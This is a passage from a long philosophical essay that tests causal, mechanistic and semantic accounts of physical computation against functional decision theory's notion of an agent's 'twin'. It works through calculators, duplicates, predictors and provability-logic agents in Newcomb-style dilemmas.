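Stomachs and rocks don't compute on this account because their states don't represent anything. Someone could give those states representational contents that met all three conditions, and then the stomachs and rocks would compute. Shagrir accepts this as a very limited pancomputationalism, on which every physical system could perform some computation in the right circumstances.

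Handling representations isn't enough for computing either. A film projector shows one picture after another, but it would run the same way if someone shuffled the frames. So its operation doesn't match any relation between the scenes in the film.

Shagrir also excludes many lookup tables. On a toy for teaching addition, pressing 3 and then 4 might light up a square marked 7, while pressing 4 and then 3 lights up a different square, also marked 7. Someone could repaint the second square with an 8 without changing the mechanism. Addition gives the same answer in either order, but nothing in the mechanism guarantees this, so Shagrir concludes that the toy doesn't implement addition. If he is right, a lookup table that matches an agent's choices on every input may not compute her decision function either.

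This verdict is hard to reconcile with his definition, which mentions only inputs and outputs. If its squares are painted correctly, the toy gives the right sum for every pair of numbers on it. The reason for excluding it seems to be its algorithm, the way it gets from the numbers to the sum.

### Doubts about modelling

Matteo Colombo's 2023 review of Shagrir's book questions whether the account makes computation as objective as Shagrir wants. Shagrir hopes that some systems have only observer-independent computational properties, and that every computing system has at least some such properties. He gives minds and brains as examples of systems with only observer-independent properties, but Colombo points out that whether they compute is still debated. Laptops certainly compute, but by Shagrir's own account their states have contents only because designers and users interpret them. Colombo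 nevertheless concludes that the account isn't subjective, and he thinks it accurately reflects how scientists of the mind use computational models.

Piccinini has a different worry, about philosophers who hope to explain how mental states get their content by describing what the brain computes. Their explanation is circular if what the brain computes depends partly on content. Shagrir accepts that these philosophers must also explain the relevant contents in some other way. He denies that this refutes the semantic account, because he sees little evidence that scientists use computation to explain away content. They mostly use it to explain abilities, such as detecting edges, and they describe those abilities in terms of what the brain represents.

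The mirroring condition has trouble with inaccurate models. A weather program computes tomorrow's temperature from today's measurements, and it still computes when its forecast is wrong, even though its inputs and outputs then don't match the weather. Shagrir allows for approximation, and he lets the target be an imaginary or counterfactual situation, so he could say that an inaccurate program models weather that might have happened. But if he allows imaginary targets without limit, almost any input-output function matches one of them. The mirroring condition would then exclude very little, and whether a system computes would depend mostly on whether its states represent something.

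## Which account picks out the right instances of an agent's algorithm?

Philosophers developed causal, mechanistic and semantic accounts of computation to explain computers and minds, not to guide decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares use Charles Peirce's distinction between *types* and *tokens* to describe what a decision theorist would need. For example, the word "noon" contains two tokens of one type, the letter "o". A causal decision theorist sets a token, her own particular act, while a functional decision theorist sets the type and thereby changes every token of it. An account of implementation should identify which physical events are tokens of that type.

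We can compare the accounts by imagining three agents who each trust a different one and face the same system in the other room. An agent cooperates if, on her account, the system is an instance of her decision function, and otherwise she defects. A real twin trusts the same account as the agent, so if she wrongly rejects her twin, both defect and she gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. If she wrongly accepts a machine that always defects, she gets nothing instead of $1,000. We can use these winnings to judge whether an account suits people who already follow functional decision theory, but not whether the theory is correct, because a causal decision theorist will reply that every cooperator passed up $1,000.

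In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill applies the literature on physical computation to the theory. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes up his argument. Both object in general terms to what accounts of physical computation imply, but neither tests particular accounts on particular systems. The verdicts below are therefore inferences from the accounts' definitions, except those attributed to a named author.

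### Another material and another design

Suppose the agent is a program on a silicon chip, and her twin is the same program on a vacuum-tube machine. On a causal account the twin is an instance of the agent's algorithm, because its parts affect one another in the same pattern as the chip's parts. The twin is also an instance on the robust mapping account, whose extra condition compares each machine's physical states with that machine's own digits, so the two machines can run at different voltages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mechanists hold that suitably organised mechanical, electronic and magnetic systems can all perform the same computation. On a semantic account the twin is an instance because the programmer who wrote the program for both machines gives their states the same contents. All three agents cooperate and collect $1,000,000.

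The verdicts are less certain if the agent is a woman and her twin is a program that copies her reasoning. A mechanist then has to answer Maley's doubts about whether brains process medium-independent vehicles. A semantic theorist has to compare two sorts of content. Shagrir suggests that the content of a brain's states may depend on the information they carry or on their biological purpose, while the content of a laptop's states depends on its designers and users. He thinks brains and laptops can still have something in common, since content helps to classify both. On his view, the woman and the program could perform the same computation even if their states get their contents in different ways, because what matters is which states share a content.

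Two calculators of different design are a simple case if the agent cares only about which function is computed. One adds 6288 and 1048 in columns, and the other counts up from 6288 through more than a thousand intermediate totals. On a causal account they implement different automata, but they also share a simpler description that pairs inputs with final displays. The robust mapping account allows this description if the mapping covers only the display. It rules out a mapping that also covers a counter still holding 1048, because the machine's physical state would then carry more information than the sum. On the mechanistic account both machines are for adding, and on a semantic account both displays represent sums.

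The theory's proponents want this verdict, since subjunctive dependence in *Cheating Death in Damascus* holds between "multiple implementations of the same mathematical function".

Their alien calculator is a harder case, because aliens who discovered arithmetic independently probably wouldn't write "7336". Suppose their machine works in binary and displays 1110010101000. Piccinini treats a calculator's addition as an operation on strings of numerals, and these two machines operate on different strings. A mechanist therefore has to pair alien numerals with human ones before she can say that the machines compute the same function. If she allows any pairing, she runs into the problems that came with unrestricted mappings. A semantic theorist can simply say that both strings stand for the same number.

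The mechanist can manage without content here, because if two machines both add counting numbers, there is only one way to match their numerals that respects addition. Suppose each counting number is given a counting number as its partner, with every number used exactly once, and that whenever a and b add up to c, their partners add up to c's partner. If the partner of 1 were some larger number k, every partner would be a multiple of k, and no number would have 1 as its partner. So 1 must be its own partner, and so must every other number, since each is a sum of 1s. An observer could therefore work out the matching from the machines' behaviour, without being told what any numeral means.

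### The reversed sign

With negative numbers, addition no longer fixes the pairing. Reversing every sign also preserves addition, since −2 and −3 add up to −5 just as 2 and 3 add up to 5. Multiplication rules out this reversal. If a calculator reversed the signs on both its keys and its display, its sums would look normal, but it would show −6 for 2 times 3.

MacAskill's foreign calculator reverses the sign only on its display. On a causal account, we can describe it either as adding or as adding and then reversing the sign, because both descriptions fit its causes. But suppose someone wants to add 2, 2 and 1 in two steps. She first gets −4. If she types −4 back in and adds 1, the machine calculates −3 and displays 3, whereas it would display the five she wanted as −5. People who read −4 as four therefore need one convention for the display and another for the keys. If we require the same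 convention for both, the foreign calculator isn't an ordinary adder in a different notation. A causal theorist can use this argument, because it concerns only how the machine behaves when someone feeds its outputs back into it.

She doesn't have to insist on a single convention, though, and the people who use the machine may not have one. If shopkeepers who use it treat −4 on the display as four coins, then on the goal-based version of the mechanistic account the machine's function is to add, because adding is how it serves them. On a semantic account, the machine adds because −4 on the display means four. Content settles the sign convention, but the mechanist can also settle it from the same facts about the shopkeepers.

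A commenter on LessWrong answers MacAskill differently, arguing that the two calculators run the same algorithm because knowing what one displays helps someone work out what the other will display. That test is too broad to define sameness, because knowing a sum also helps someone work out twice the sum, but a machine that adds and then doubles is computing something else.

If users determine what a machine's states mean, the advice given to an agent may depend on conventions that don't affect her payoff. Suppose her twin is a machine that runs her program. Its lamp lights when the program returns 1, and the experimenter's equipment records a lit lamp as cooperation. A lit lamp also means "cooperate" in the manufacturer's handbook, but then a new edition swaps the words "cooperate" and "defect". An agent who lets the handbook decide what the machine computes now thinks that it runs the opposite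 of her rule. She expects it to cooperate if she defects, so she defects. The machine reasons the same way from the same information, so its lamp stays dark and each player gets $1,000.

Shagrir's view avoids this result, because swapping two contents doesn't change how the machine's states are grouped. If only designers and users supply the lamp's content, a passer-by can't change the computation by reading the lamp differently either. But suppose the lamp can also glow dimly, and the new handbook moves "dim" from the heading "defect" to the heading "cooperate". On Shagrir's view, this regrouping could change what the machine computes, even if the experimenter's equipment still responds to a dim lamp as it did before.

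If the experimenter starts recording a lit lamp as defection, the agent does have to think again, because the payoffs have changed. She can add the new convention to her graph as part of how the money depends on the lamp, and she needn't revise her view of what the machine computes.

### Must "cooperate" mean the same for both twins?

The word "cooperate", like "I", refers to something different for each twin, because each has in mind a button in her own room that makes the other twin richer.

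Another of the LessWrong comments describes an agent in a red room whose twin is in a blue one. Her program is in the language C. His is in an invented language called c, which is the same except that capital and small letters exchange their roles. The agent reasons as follows:

1. Suppose the program cooperates in her situation, and consider the complete record of the steps that lead to this choice.
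2. If someone exchanges "red" and "blue" throughout the record, the result is still a legitimate run of the program. So the program also cooperates when its own room is blue and the other room is red.
3. Translating a program from C into c never changes what it does. So the twin cooperates.
4. By the same reasoning, if the program defects in her situation, the twin defects too. She is therefore choosing between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and she cooperates.

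This argument works even though "red" and "cooperate" pick out different things for the two players. It requires that the program decide the same way whatever the colour of its room, and that anyone who swaps two names swap them everywhere. Suppose someone swaps "cooperate" and "defect" in both the payoff description and the output. The program still makes the choice that enriches both players, though that choice now has the other name. If she swaps the words only in the output, the program makes the opposite choice. The same issue arose with the reversed-display calculator, because its keys and display followed different conventions.

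So "cooperate" must play the same part in each twin's rule and have the same effect on the payoffs. A causal theorist can describe both without mentioning meaning.

The argument fails if the program's output depends on whether the room is red. The twins then compute the same function on different observations, and it may return "cooperate" for one and "defect" for the other. So correctly identifying two systems as computing the same function doesn't guarantee that they will act alike. The agent also has to know how the function's outputs for their two inputs are related.

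### Identical twins in different surroundings

Suppose the twins are physically identical, and their surroundings differ only in ways that neither can detect. On causal accounts, including the robust mapping account, they compute the same function. Externalists such as Burge would say they compute different functions if one lived with water and the other with twater, a chemically different liquid that seems the same. An agent who relied on externalism would therefore defect, while one who relied on Egan's account would cooperate.

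Shagrir describes a sensor that moves from a visual task to an auditory one. Its middle output had the same content as its low output in the first task, but has the same content as its high output in the second. He thinks the sensor now performs a different computation, though nothing inside it has changed. Suppose each twin contains such a sensor, one using it to see and the other to hear, and the same voltages pass through both. The twins press the same button, even though on Shagrir's view their sensors compute different things.

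Identical machines can also have different purposes. Daniel Dennett imagined a drinks machine, built to accept American quarters, that somebody moves to Panama, where a local coin has the same size and weight. Its purpose may now be to detect the Panamanian coin, but it responds to any coin as it did before. A mechanist who lets a machine's wider surroundings fix its function may therefore have to distinguish between machines that always behave the same way.

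The twin's surroundings still matter to the agent if they change what an output does, for example if someone has wired the twin's buttons the other way round. She then needs to know about the wiring, but she can find that out without knowing what the twin's states represent.

### An economy organised like the agent

All three accounts rule out the rock in the sun as an instance of the agent's function. Its temperatures don't cause one another in the right way, it isn't for computing, and its states don't represent her choice. The economy is a harder case, because MacAskill's remark that part of it might have "just happened to be isomorphic" to the agent's algorithm could mean two things.

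Prices in an economy might match the steps of an agent's deliberation once, by luck. Causal accounts exclude this case because a refinery fire would have broken the match. But suppose each part of her algorithm corresponds to its own group of firms, and the groups would affect one another as the parts do, whatever state they started in. Nobody planned this, and the firms also happen to be in the state that corresponds to the dilemma she now faces.

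On a causal account, this economy is an instance of her function, which is the result a functional decision theorist should want. Suppose she owns shares that will gain $2,000,000 if the firms reach the state that corresponds to "defect". If her function returns "defect", she gets $1,000 from the dilemma and $2,000,000 from the shares. If it returns "cooperate", she gets $1,000,000. Ignoring the economy would lead her to cooperate and cost her $1,001,000, whereas counting the market cost her $999,000 when the match was only a coincidence.

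She would ignore the economy on the mechanistic account, because the firms exist to sell things and their resemblance to her reasoning serves nobody's goals. She would also ignore it on a semantic account, because no price means "cooperate". MacAskill thinks the effects on the economy are clearly irrelevant to her choice. That seems right about a lucky run of prices, but an economy with this organisation is a twin made of firms. Such an economy is too unlikely to be worth planning for, but it suggests that requiring purpose or content excludes coincidences for the wrong reason.

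### A duplicate that formed by chance

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to turn a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. Suppose the agent's twin is a copy of her that formed this way. Both players learn that one of them formed by chance, but neither can tell which, since they seem to remember the same childhood. On causal accounts, including the robust mapping account, each is an instance of the other's function because their bodies work the same way, so they cooperate and get $1,000,000 each.

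The mechanistic account gives a different verdict if functions come from past selection. The copy has no ancestors, so its brain isn't for anything and doesn't compute. Each player concludes that they aren't computing the same function, because one of them isn't computing at all. Both defect and get $1,000. Each loses $999,000 because of a fact about the past that makes no difference to how either deliberates.

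Supporters of selected-effects theories often accept that the copy would have no functions, but reply that a theory of real hearts and brains needn't cover such an unlikely event. That reply is fair from a biologist but less convincing from a functional decision theorist, because she argues for her own theory using far-fetched cases, such as alien calculators on the far side of the universe.

Piccinini's goal-based theory handles the copy better. The copy's heart pumps and its brain guides it towards food, so both already help it to survive. The theory requires a *regular* contribution from the type of organ, not from each individual organ, so a brain that is one minute old can qualify if it belongs to the same type as other brains. Piccinini would presumably class it with them, since he wants functions to rest on current causal powers.

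A chip that formed by chance is harder for the goal-based theory. Suppose lightning in a desert produces an exact copy of the chip that runs the agent's program, and nobody owns or uses the copy. The theory traces an artefact's function to its makers or users, and this chip has neither. It could still have a function if it belongs to the same type as chips that people do use. It does if a shared structure is enough, but not if things of one type must also share an origin.

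The experimenter would become the chip's user if she connected it to a button. She might only want it to press the button now and then, and not care how it decides. The chip would work the same way whatever she wanted, so her intentions shouldn't determine whether the agent cooperates with it.

On semantic accounts, whether a copy runs the agent's algorithm depends on where its states get their content. Davidson held that his copy would at first have no thoughts, because its words had no history of contact with the things they seemed to be about. If he is right, the copy's states represent nothing, so by Shagrir's definition it doesn't compute, and an agent who relied on that definition would defect. On Egan's account, the copy shares the agent's mathematical contents, so an agent who relied on that account would cooperate.

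The copy illustrates a general argument. A system's response to an input depends on how the system works now, but its purpose can depend on its past or on whom it serves, and the content of its states, meaning what they represent, can depend on its history or surroundings. Purpose and content can therefore change without changing how the system would respond to any input. An account that requires purpose or content of this kind for computation will exclude some systems whose outputs match the agent's on every input. It can also include systems whose outputs don't match, since a machine built to compute her function keeps that purpose when its button jams.

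A mechanist could reply that functional decision theory requires more than matching outputs, because it excludes correlations that come from something like eye colour. But the copy also reaches its choices by the same steps as the agent, and a causal account already distinguishes that from a mere correlation. The mechanist could also say that purposes were meant to separate computers from stomachs and planets, and that it is acceptable if they also exclude a few freak duplicates. Whether it is acceptable depends on what the account is for. An agent who faces such a duplicate would lose $999,000 by drawing a distinction that is of no use to her.

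### A twin that malfunctions

Purpose is more helpful when a twin makes an error, because it lets a mechanist say that she failed to compute her function. On causal accounts, she computed a different function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same is true on semantic accounts.

Suppose a twin reasons like the agent when rested but always defects when tired, and let t be the probability that the twin is tired now. Cooperating is worth $1,000,000(1 − t) on average. Defecting is worth $1,000, because the twin then defects whether tired or rested. The agent should therefore cooperate if t is below 0.999. If the agent relied on a strict causal account, she might conclude that the twin computes a different function and so defect even if t were only 0.01, which would cost her $989,000 on average. On the mechanistic account, the twin might count as a faulty instance of the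 agent's function whatever the value of t, and an agent who relied on this would cooperate even if the twin were certain to be tired.

The agent therefore needs to know when the twin goes wrong and what the twin does then, not just whether the twin runs her algorithm. A full causal description would include this. It might also show that the agent herself would defect if she were tired. In that case both players compute the same function, with tiredness as one of its inputs, and they differ now only because one of them is tired.

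*Miscomputing Individualistically* holds that a system's own functional structure reveals what it computes. If that is right, the agent can predict what the twin will do from the twin's structure. Saying that the twin *ought* to have done something else then adds only that somebody might want to repair her.

It is also hard to find a notion of type that suits both a broken chip and the chip from the desert. To say that a broken chip is supposed to add, Piccinini has to class it with working chips, although it no longer has their causal powers. Classing chips by shared origin would justify this but would exclude the desert chip. He could class them by structure instead, since a broken chip usually resembles a working one, but then he would have to say how much similarity is enough.

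### A predictor who represents the agent without running her algorithm

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the predictor in Newcomb's problem "is not literally implementing the same decision function as the agent" but has an accurate mental representation of that function, so that the agent "in effect" has a twin inside the predictor's mind. But they define subjunctive dependence for systems that compute the same function. If the predictor as a whole doesn't compute the agent's function, something inside her must compute it for the definition to apply.

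The predictor may work through the agent's program by hand, step by step, on scratch paper. Each variable has its own place on the page, and what she has written so far causes her to write the next line as the program requires. On a causal account, the predictor and her paper together implement the program. In this case, the agent takes one box and finds $1,000,000 in it.

Suppose instead that the predictor has a description of the agent's decision function and proves from it that the agent will take one box. She has the description, but nothing in her brain or on her paper carries out the function's steps. Her proof also covers only this one problem, so it doesn't give her the function's other outputs. On a causal account, then, neither she nor her proof is an instance of the agent's function. An agent who relied on that account would take both boxes. The predictor could prove this too,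 so she would leave the closed box empty and the agent would get $1,000.

A mechanist could accept some predictors of this second kind. If a predictor has a general method for working out what the agent would do in any dilemma, its purpose is to return the agent's output for each input, so it computes her function, perhaps by a very different algorithm. A proof that settles only one choice doesn't have that purpose.

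Shagrir's account gives a more interesting reason to accept the general method. He treats computing as modelling, and the method models the agent. It maps descriptions of dilemmas to predictions, and this mapping has the same mathematical form as the agent's mapping from dilemmas to choices. The predictor's states represent the agent, while the agent's states represent boxes and money, but on Shagrir's view systems with different contents can perform the same computation. So representing the agent here helps make the predictor's process a computation of her function. A proof about one choice still doesn't compute that function, because it doesn't share the form of a function that covers many dilemmas.

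Many predictors don't represent the agent's reasoning. MacAskill imagines one who knows that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Another knows how the agent chose in the past, and a third paints one of the boxes the agent's favourite colour. MacAskill expects functional decision theory to recommend taking both boxes in such cases, which he thinks make up the vast majority of Newcomb problems. These predictors aren't instances of the agent's function under any of the three accounts, so the theory does recommend taking both boxes.

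The 2026 essay argues that an agent's choice shouldn't depend on which method a predictor uses if the methods always give the same prediction. In its example, a gene goes with taking both boxes 99.9% of the time. One predictor tests for the gene and puts $3,000 in the first box if the agent doesn't have it. Another runs a simulation that is also right 99.9% of the time and errs in exactly the same cases. The second box contains $1,000 either way. According to the essay, a functional decision theorist takes both boxes if the predictor uses the gene test but only one if the predictor uses the simulation.

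A commenter replies that a simulation that always agrees with the gene can't be responding to the agent's theory of choice, so she should take both boxes in both cases. To test this, suppose the second box contained a bill for $1,000 instead of cash, payable by whoever takes it. Almost everyone would leave it behind, whatever their genes. A real simulation of the agent would predict this, while the gene test would give the same result as before. So either the two methods don't always agree, or the supposed simulation isn't simulating her reasoning. A record of matching outputs can therefore mislead an agent unless she also knows what would happen in cases that haven't arisen.

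### The verdicts side by side

In the table, "yes" means that the system computes the agent's function according to the account. An asterisk marks a verdict that an author gives for the case or a close parallel. The other verdicts are inferences, as is the whole second column, which gives the answer that would best serve a functional decision theorist.

| System | Best answer for the agent | Causal or robust mapping | Mechanistic | Semantic |
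|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin running the same program in another material | Yes | Yes | Yes* | Yes |
| Calculators of different design | Same function | Same function, different algorithms | Same function, different algorithms | Same function |
| Calculator with the reversed sign | Depends on what its output leads to | Open, unless one convention must cover keys and display | Adds, if adding serves its users | Adds, if the sign marks positive numbers* |
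| Rock, or an economy that matches once by luck | No | No* | No* | No* |
| Economy organised like the algorithm | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Twin that malfunctions | Depends on when and how it errs | Computes another function* | Fails to compute its function* | Computes another function* |
| Duplicate that formed by chance | Yes | Yes | Past selection: no. Goal-based: yes for a person, unclear for a chip | Content from history: no. Egan: yes |
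| Identical twins in different surroundings | Yes, if their outputs affect the money alike | Yes | Yes, unless surroundings change their functions | Externalists: no*. Egan: yes*. Shagrir: yes, unless contents regroup the states* |
| Predictor who represents the procedure without running it | Yes | No | Yes for a general method, no for a single proof | Shagrir: yes for a general method, no for a single proof |

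## Could dependence on a computation replace sameness of algorithm?

On a causal account, a predictor who merely proves that the agent will take one box isn't running the agent's algorithm. The agent still does better if she treats the prediction as dependent on her choice. So perhaps she doesn't need to know which systems run her algorithm. She could instead ask what would be different if her decision function returned something else, and treat all of that as dependent on her choice.

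Yudkowsky and Soares define subjunctive dependence for systems that compute the same function, but they also apply it to a scribe in Paris who does no arithmetic. She watches a calculator and writes down what it displays. Her writing depends subjunctively on the calculator's output because she would have written something else if the display had been different.

Defenders of the theory use this idea to answer MacAskill's example of the calculator with the reversed sign. One of them argues online that this calculator has to work out the ordinary answer to 2 + 2 before it can display −4. Both calculators' displays therefore depend on the same sum, and reversing the sign always converts one display into the other. Another participant asks why we shouldn't say instead that the ordinary calculator depends on the reversed one. A third replies that the direction doesn't matter, because dependence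 means only that, for any given input, the two outputs correspond in every possible world where both calculators work properly.

A reply to the 2026 essay against functional decision theory applies the same idea to Newcomb's problem. The agent can assume that her program returns "one box" and work out what this implies about the prediction, whatever language the predictor works in.

Dependence also covers cases that sameness misses. Suppose the agent's function returns the amount she pays into a joint fund, and another machine runs the same calculation but pays in twice the result. The two compute different functions, but she should still take the machine's payment into account when she chooses her own.

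### When the translation does the computing

If any translation is acceptable, though, everything depends on the agent's function, for much the same reason that Putnam's rock ran every automaton. Suppose the agent faces a different dilemma each day, and somebody measures the depth of a river at noon.

| Day | Agent's choice | Depth of river (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Cooperate | 212 |
| Tuesday | Defect | 207 |
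| Wednesday | Defect | 219 |
| Thursday | Cooperate | 203 |
| Friday | Cooperate | 215 |

No depth occurs twice, so we can write a translation in which 203, 212 and 215 mean "cooperate" and 207 and 219 mean "defect". The translated depths then match her choices on all five days. If this match is enough for dependence, then when she imagines defecting on Friday, she must also imagine the river at a different depth.

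We couldn't have written this translation before Friday, because we had to know her choice to decide what 215 meant. A defender can therefore exclude the river by requiring people to fix the translation in advance. Requiring the translation to work for every input the agent's function could receive, not just the five that came up, would also exclude the river.

But another translation passes them. Before each dilemma, a clerk types its details on a sheet of paper. A translator turns each sheet into a choice by consulting a list, made in advance, of what the agent's function returns for every possible dilemma. This gives the right choice every time. Yet the sheet doesn't depend on the agent's choice, because the clerk would have typed the same details whatever the agent's function returned.

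In this case, the list does all the computing. If the dilemmas differ in ten yes-or-no facts, it has 1,024 entries, as many as a full table of the agent's function. The translation between the two calculators takes one line, however many sums they can do, and a child who can't add could use it to turn −7336 into 7336. So a defender might require the translation to be simple, or at least much simpler than the function.

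A simplicity rule excludes the clerk's sheet, but it can also exclude real dependence. Suppose a predictor writes her predictions in a code that swaps "one box" and "two boxes" in a random half of the 1,024 dilemmas. Reading her notes then takes a list as long as the translator's, but the agent should still take the coded prediction into account. The obvious way to distinguish her notes from the clerk's sheet is to say that they would have been different if her function had returned something else, but the translation was supposed to explain that dependence.

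### Is this a restricted mapping account?

These limits closely resemble the counterfactual restriction on mappings and the limits researchers place on redescriptions of neural networks. The robust mapping account would also exclude the clerk's sheet, because the sheet carries more information than the choice does.

So a defender who explains dependence by limited translations has largely adopted a restricted mapping account. Her version demands less because it covers only outputs, not the steps that lead to them. She can count the scribe, the predictor's proof and the machine that pays double as dependent on the computation without finding the agent's algorithm in any of them. That is an advantage for a decision theorist, but MacAskill could still ask what makes one set of limits correct.

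### Dependence as part of the agent's beliefs

A defender could explain the difference between the coded note and the clerk's sheet by what the agent can infer. If she knows the dilemma and the code, she can suppose that her function returns "one box" and infer what is in the note. She learns nothing new about the sheet this way, because she already knows what the clerk typed. But if she had already worked out her function's output and the prediction, she would learn nothing new about the note either. Dependence in this sense is relative to what someone hasn't yet worked out. The commenter who replied to the 2026 essay accepts this, and points out that an agent who is still deliberating doesn't yet know her choice.

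Yudkowsky and Soares also give the agent's beliefs a central role. In their view, she constructs her hypotheticals, the scenarios she compares when she chooses, from her beliefs and uses them as tools, like notes on scratch paper. They considered defining an operation that would update her beliefs on the supposition that a given logical sentence was true, but they didn't know how to define it, so they had her supply a graph of what depends on what. This fits Demski's comparison of such hypotheticals with a Bayesian's subjective probabilities.

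This protects the theory from part of MacAskill's objection. If the arrows in an agent's graph express her own view of what depends on what, the theory can give her definite advice even if no fact determines which algorithm her twin runs. She also doesn't have to settle the dispute between causal, mechanistic and semantic accounts before she acts.

However, it weakens the claim that functional decision theory reliably gains more utility than its rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares make this claim for dilemmas in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that dilemma. If an agent and her twin each leave the arrow to the other's act out of their graphs, both defect and get $1,000 each, just as two causal decision theorists would. A defender can call the agent's graph wrong only if something outside her beliefs makes a graph right or wrong. Otherwise, she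 has followed the theory correctly and gained nothing by it.

The other condition, that the outcome depend only on the agent's behaviour, has a similar problem. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post based on his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Wolfgang Schwarz asks what kind of dependence they mean. If it is evidential, he thinks evidential decision theory will often do better. If it is subjunctive, a causal decision theorist will reply that the outcome in Newcomb's problem also depends on what is already in the closed box, which the agent can't control. If dependence is subjective too, each agent could decide for herself which dilemmas are fair tests of her theory.

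Demski's comparison with probabilities is only partly helpful. A forecaster's probabilities are subjective, but if she keeps giving a 90 per cent chance of rain on days that stay dry, people can see that her forecasts are poor. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the agent's function had returned the other output. The agent can check her graph indirectly, by seeing whether her twin matched her in other dilemmas, but she must then assume that the connection also holds in this one.

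Another reply to the 2026 essay argues that causal graphs are in almost the same position, because Pearl's definitions of causation are ultimately circular. Causation may have no satisfactory definition, but experimenters can flip a switch at random and watch what follows, or install different programs in two machines and compare the results. But they can't make one function return two different values for the same input.

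### Supposing a different kind of agent

Schwarz also asks why the agent should suppose a mathematical falsehood at all. When mathematicians suppose something impossible, they accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions. By that standard, if the agent's function had returned an output it can't return, the closed box would be empty and would also contain $1,000,000. Anyone who found a better way to reason from impossible suppositions would still have to say what else changes. Schwarz asks whether the function's output for one problem can change while its outputs for other problems stay the same. An agent whose twin faces a slightly different dilemma would need to know this.

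He suggests that she could instead suppose, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". Some possible agents do choose A, so this supposition is not impossible.

The suggestion works well for a predictor who has studied the agent. If the agent had been the kind who takes one box, the predictor would have studied a one-boxer and put $1,000,000 in the closed box. This holds whether the predictor used a simulation, a proof or a long conversation, so the agent doesn't have to decide which of these runs its algorithm.

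Yudkowsky and Soares had already rejected a similar variant, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They object that the predictor predicts the output of the function she actually uses, so she would also have to imagine that function giving a different output, which brings back the impossible supposition. The objection is good if she imagines switching functions at the last moment, but weaker if she imagines having been a different kind of agent all along, because the predictor would then have studied that agent.

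Schwarz's suggestion works less well when the two players have no shared history. Suppose an agent on Earth plays the twin dilemma against an alien whose species developed the same decision theory independently. Her being the kind of agent who cooperates would not have changed the alien, so she defects. The alien does the same, and each gets $1,000. It is also unclear what else an agent should change when she imagines being a different kind of agent. If a predictor bases its prediction on a gene that most two-boxers have, it isn't obvious whether an agent who imagines being a one-boxer should also imagine having different genes.

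### Deciding by proof

The gene also causes trouble for an agent who asks what she would expect if she learned that her function returned "one box". She would expect to lack the gene and find $1,000,000, so she would take one box. The 2026 essay argues that this turns functional decision theory into a form of evidential decision theory. It adds that counting only other algorithms doesn't help, because an algorithm might check for the gene.

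The commenter on the essay tries to avoid this by relying on deduction instead of statistical correlation. *Modal updateless decision theory* formalizes this idea using provability logic, which deals with statements about what is provable. The theory is Vladimir Slepnev's modal version of updateless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory.

*From halting oracles to modal logic*, a tutorial on the theory, represents both the agent and the world as programs. In its example, the world program runs the agent's program and returns 10 if the agent chooses the first of two actions and 5 otherwise. The agent's program contains a description of itself and of the world. It looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the counting numbers, that one of its actions leads to 10. Such a proof exists for the first action, so the agent chooses it. To let the agent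 find every proof, the tutorial gives it a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that determines whether a statement is provable.

If there are more than two outcomes, the agent can start with the best and work down. In the twin dilemma, assuming that Peano arithmetic proves only truths, it would reason as follows:

1. The best outcome for the agent is $1,001,000. If it could prove that one of its actions led there, it would choose that action and receive the money. But its twin runs the same program and would choose the same action, and nobody gets $1,001,000 when both players act alike. So there is no such proof.
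2. The next best outcome is $1,000,000. The world program runs the agent's program for both players, so the agent can prove that if it cooperates, both players cooperate and it gets $1,000,000. It therefore cooperates.

The agent only looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I cooperate, I get $1,000,000", so it never has to describe an impossible world. One researcher sees an advantage in not having to identify the agent within the universe, since the agent treats any program that is provably equivalent to its own as a copy. This approach also handles the river case. If the world program calculates the river's depth from the rainfall, the agent can prove that the depth is the same whichever action it takes.

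*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses provability logic to design programs that read each other's source code before they play. Two such programs can cooperate even if their code differs, and neither cooperates with an opponent that defects. According to *A primer on provability logic*, two of the researchers wrote software that works out how any two such programs would play, which the team used to check the paper's examples.

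These models assume that someone has already described the players as programs. That is reasonable for software, but MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about which program describes a brain or an economy. If an agent instead considered all possible programs as candidates for the world, nobody would have to mark where its own program appeared, but someone would still have to say how good each program's output was. Reading an amount of money off the raw states of a simulated universe would require a mapping from those states to dollars, so the problem of implementation would recur when assigning payoffs.

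Modal updateless decision theory also has difficulty with predictors who use proofs. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the box only if she can prove that the agent will take one box. The agent takes its default action, which its programmer specified for cases where it can't prove that any action leads to any outcome. The researchers had reached a different answer on a whiteboard, and found their mistake when their software's result differed.

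Another result extends the problem to every decision theory that fits this framework. In one world, the agent gets a good outcome only if it is provable that it takes action A, and in another, only if it is provable that it doesn't. Always taking A succeeds in the first world and never taking it succeeds in the second, but no decision theory of this kind succeeds in both. So although copies are easy to recognise in this framework, it doesn't satisfactorily explain how a prediction by proof depends on the agent.

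### Which programs does the physical world run?

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of ideal agents, said in a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP that nobody had fully formalised updateless or functional decision theory. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* presents a formal decision theory that defines which computations a physical universe runs.

Kosoy and Appel begin with a problem in older models, which separate the agent from its environment and so need *bridge rules* that say where in the physical world the agent's observations and actions are. They point out that a bridge rule for a cloud of dust in outer space is about as easy to specify as one for a robot's computer. Before the agent has much evidence, it therefore finds it equally plausible that it is the dust cloud or the computer. This is related to Putnam's problem about the rock.

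In their own theory, a hypothesis is a joint belief about what programs return and the state of the physical world. An operation called the *bridge transform* uses such a hypothesis to determine which facts about programs the physical world settles. Roughly, it holds the physical state fixed, changes what a program returns, and checks whether the hypothesis still allows the combination.

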